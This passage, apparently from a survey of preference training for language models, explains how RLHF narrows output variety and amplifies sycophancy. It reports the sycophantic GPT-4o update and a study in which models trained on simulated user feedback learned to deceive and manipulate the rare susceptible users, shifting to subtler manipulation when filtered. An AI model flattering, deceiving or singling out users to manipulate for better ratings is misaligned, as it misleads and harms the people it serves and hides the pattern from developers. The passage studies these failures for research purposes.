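Even if every answer is tested fairly, training can still narrow what the assistant writes. In the recipe example, 51.7% of votes went to the plain recipe, so the pooled reward model scored it 0.07 above the one with allergens. If the starting model gives both equally often, the trained model gives the plain recipe 80% of the time when τ is 0.05 and 99.9% of the time when τ is 0.01. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result, in which a model gives the majority's favorite far more often than the size of the majority would justify.

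The paper traces the problem to the penalty, which ties how varied the answers are to how close they stay to the starting model's. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two separately, so a developer can put more weight on variety without also holding the model closer to the starting model.

Raters' tastes narrow the output further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and others (not the Zhang who surveyed five countries) that raters tend to prefer the answer that is more probable under a base model, even when both answers are equally correct. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce this *typicality bias*, and collecting more votes wouldn't remove it.

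Other studies have measured the narrowing itself. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which, after alignment, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Training on example answers had preserved variety, and DPO then reduced it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a study that asked models to draw at random from a distribution. The models could describe the distribution correctly but kept giving one answer, and the problem got worse at every stage of training after the first.

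That last result suggests that the model can still produce the unusual answers. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends this for collecting training data, since raters can then judge answers that the model would rarely give if asked for only one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to protect variety later in the process, such as keeping rare, high-quality answers when choosing which comparisons to train on.

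Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are more varied than the human writing they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the data, and that training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. Users also want the same answer every time when a question has only one right answer.

### How a small tilt becomes sycophancy

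*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they conflict with the facts or with sound judgment. It often increases after RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.2. If all agreeing answers score the same and all correcting answers score the same, perfect training gives these results:

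| Penalty weight (τ) | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

When scores vary within each group, training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(reward / τ) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones when τ is small.

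The danger also depends on the starting model's confidence, and is greatest on questions where the model was already uncertain. If the model agrees with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same tilt with τ = 0.1 raises that to just 0.7%.

When the penalty is strong, the average log-odds of the raters' choices determine whether training makes the model more sycophantic. Better corrections can therefore outweigh a mild preference for flattery, even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the correction is so good. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so training makes the model agree less.

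To measure how common the tilt toward agreement is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

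The reward models therefore favored correction on most prompts, and how sycophantic an assistant becomes depends on which questions its users ask. The test also covered only questions with known answers. When a user wants approval for quitting a job, the reward model has much less information for judging the response.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example, this change subtracts 0.2 from the score of every agreeing answer, which keeps agreement at 30%. They didn't test it, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer needs to detect agreement reliably and to know that the user is wrong, because penalizing agreement with users who are right would teach the model to contradict them.

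### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

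OpenAI released the update because offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. User approval was a poor check here because the update had trained the model to win it.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the ratings. Ratings from users could plausibly be worse than ratings from hired staff, because someone who rates an answer to their own question may hold the mistaken belief the question expresses, while an independent rater may not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy for this reason, but none of the ratings in their study came from the person who had asked the question.

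### Learning whom to manipulate

An assistant trained on user ratings could also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with nearly everyone else.

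The formula for the perfectly trained model applies to each prompt separately, which suggests why such a small share is enough. If something in a conversation reveals that the user will reward manipulation, the model gets more reward by manipulating that user, however rare such users are. Their rarity only makes the pattern slower to learn and harder for a developer to notice in an average.

Williams and colleagues added safety training and used other language models to filter out bad conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes the models switched to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, with their weaknesses written into their descriptions, so the experiment shows that training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often this happens with real people.

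Later work with real people supports one part of the mechanism. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward advice that made people less willing to resolve their conflicts. The experiments didn't include training a model on the ratings, so they don't show whether a model would learn to pick out the most susceptible users.

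### When fixing one bias creates another

The natural response to a known bias is to subtract it from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this on length bias, since reward models often favor long answers. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with RLHF and reduced its reward for every token (the unit of text that language models process) in its answers.

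| Measure | Without penalty | With the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that score and the length would have called the correction a success. RLHF without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

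Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Words like "probably" and "I'm not certain" use tokens, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway, so dropping the caveats is an easy way to shorten a response. Brevity may have caused some of the lost accuracy, since the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of overconfidence.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because telling someone they are wrong takes more explanation. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

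Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere or made the answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Different starting models can produce the same test results and then change in different ways under training. One published method, for example, reduced the correlation between length and reward across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, several reward models ended up favoring short answers more strongly than they had originally favored long ones.

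The alternative is to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among many answers, and then measure what else has changed. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together, with at least two different starting models, though this can't rule out side effects that nobody measured.

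### Users as annotators

Users still have one big advantage over hired raters, which is that they know what they were asking for. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, but a busy user may tap either one just to dismiss the question. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to identify which users are paying attention.

Their idea is to have two different models write the answers. If people who read carefully prefer model A's answers a share μ (mu) of the time, a user with attentiveness η picks A with probability

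½ + η × (μ − ½).

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A 74% of the time, while a user with η = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, that is about 37 choices of A against 27, which is usually enough to tell the two users apart. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users and then scores each user, without reading any of the answers.

We can't work out both how careful users are and how much better one model is from their choices alone. If users pick A 60% of the time, they may be careful readers who slightly prefer A, or careless readers choosing between a very good model and a very bad one. Cai and Li suggest having experts judge a few dozen pairs to find out which is true.

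They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each and trained a model on the votes of the most attentive 80%. In four tests, this raised its win rate over the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points compared with using everyone's votes. When the same model wrote both answers, the filter could not identify careless users and made no difference. When one model was much better than the other, careless users were easy to identify, but the poor answers made the training data less useful. A moderate gap worked about as well as a large one.

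Like Huang and colleagues' reliability scores, the filter can misclassify users with unusual tastes as careless. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone, and they suggest grouping users when it isn't. The filter also doesn't correct for sycophancy. If model A is more flattering, the users who respond most reliably to flattery look the most attentive.

Another approach is to measure the bias and subtract it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for votes by AI judges, which are cheap but tend to favor long answers. The method collects both AI and human votes on a small set of answer pairs, uses the differences to estimate how far the AI votes distort the training loss, and corrects the loss on the large set. In principle, a developer could treat users' quick taps like the AI votes and careful judgments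 like the human votes. But someone would have to decide whose careful judgments to trust, and on matters of taste the user's tap may be the better evidence.

### Paying or persuading users to explore

The exploration methods described here only change which answers the model writes and which ones people compare. They don't involve paying or persuading users, and none of these studies tested doing so with an assistant. Cai and Li mention credit points or badges for attentive feedback as a possible future addition, but these would reward people for judging carefully, not for trying something unusual.

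Developers also have less need for incentives than a restaurant site does. A user who sees two answers side by side can read the strange one and still use the other, so exploring takes only a little of her time. The need is greater when she has to act on an answer to find out how good it is. Someone who asks for a training plan can follow only one, and won't know for months whether it was any good. A payment or a carefully designed recommendation might help her, as it might help the diner who has to risk an evening at the odd new restaurant.

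Badges could even reduce what the developer learns. If a badge depends on estimated attentiveness, the surest way to earn it is to pick the answer most people would prefer, so users with unusual tastes would have a reason to hide them.
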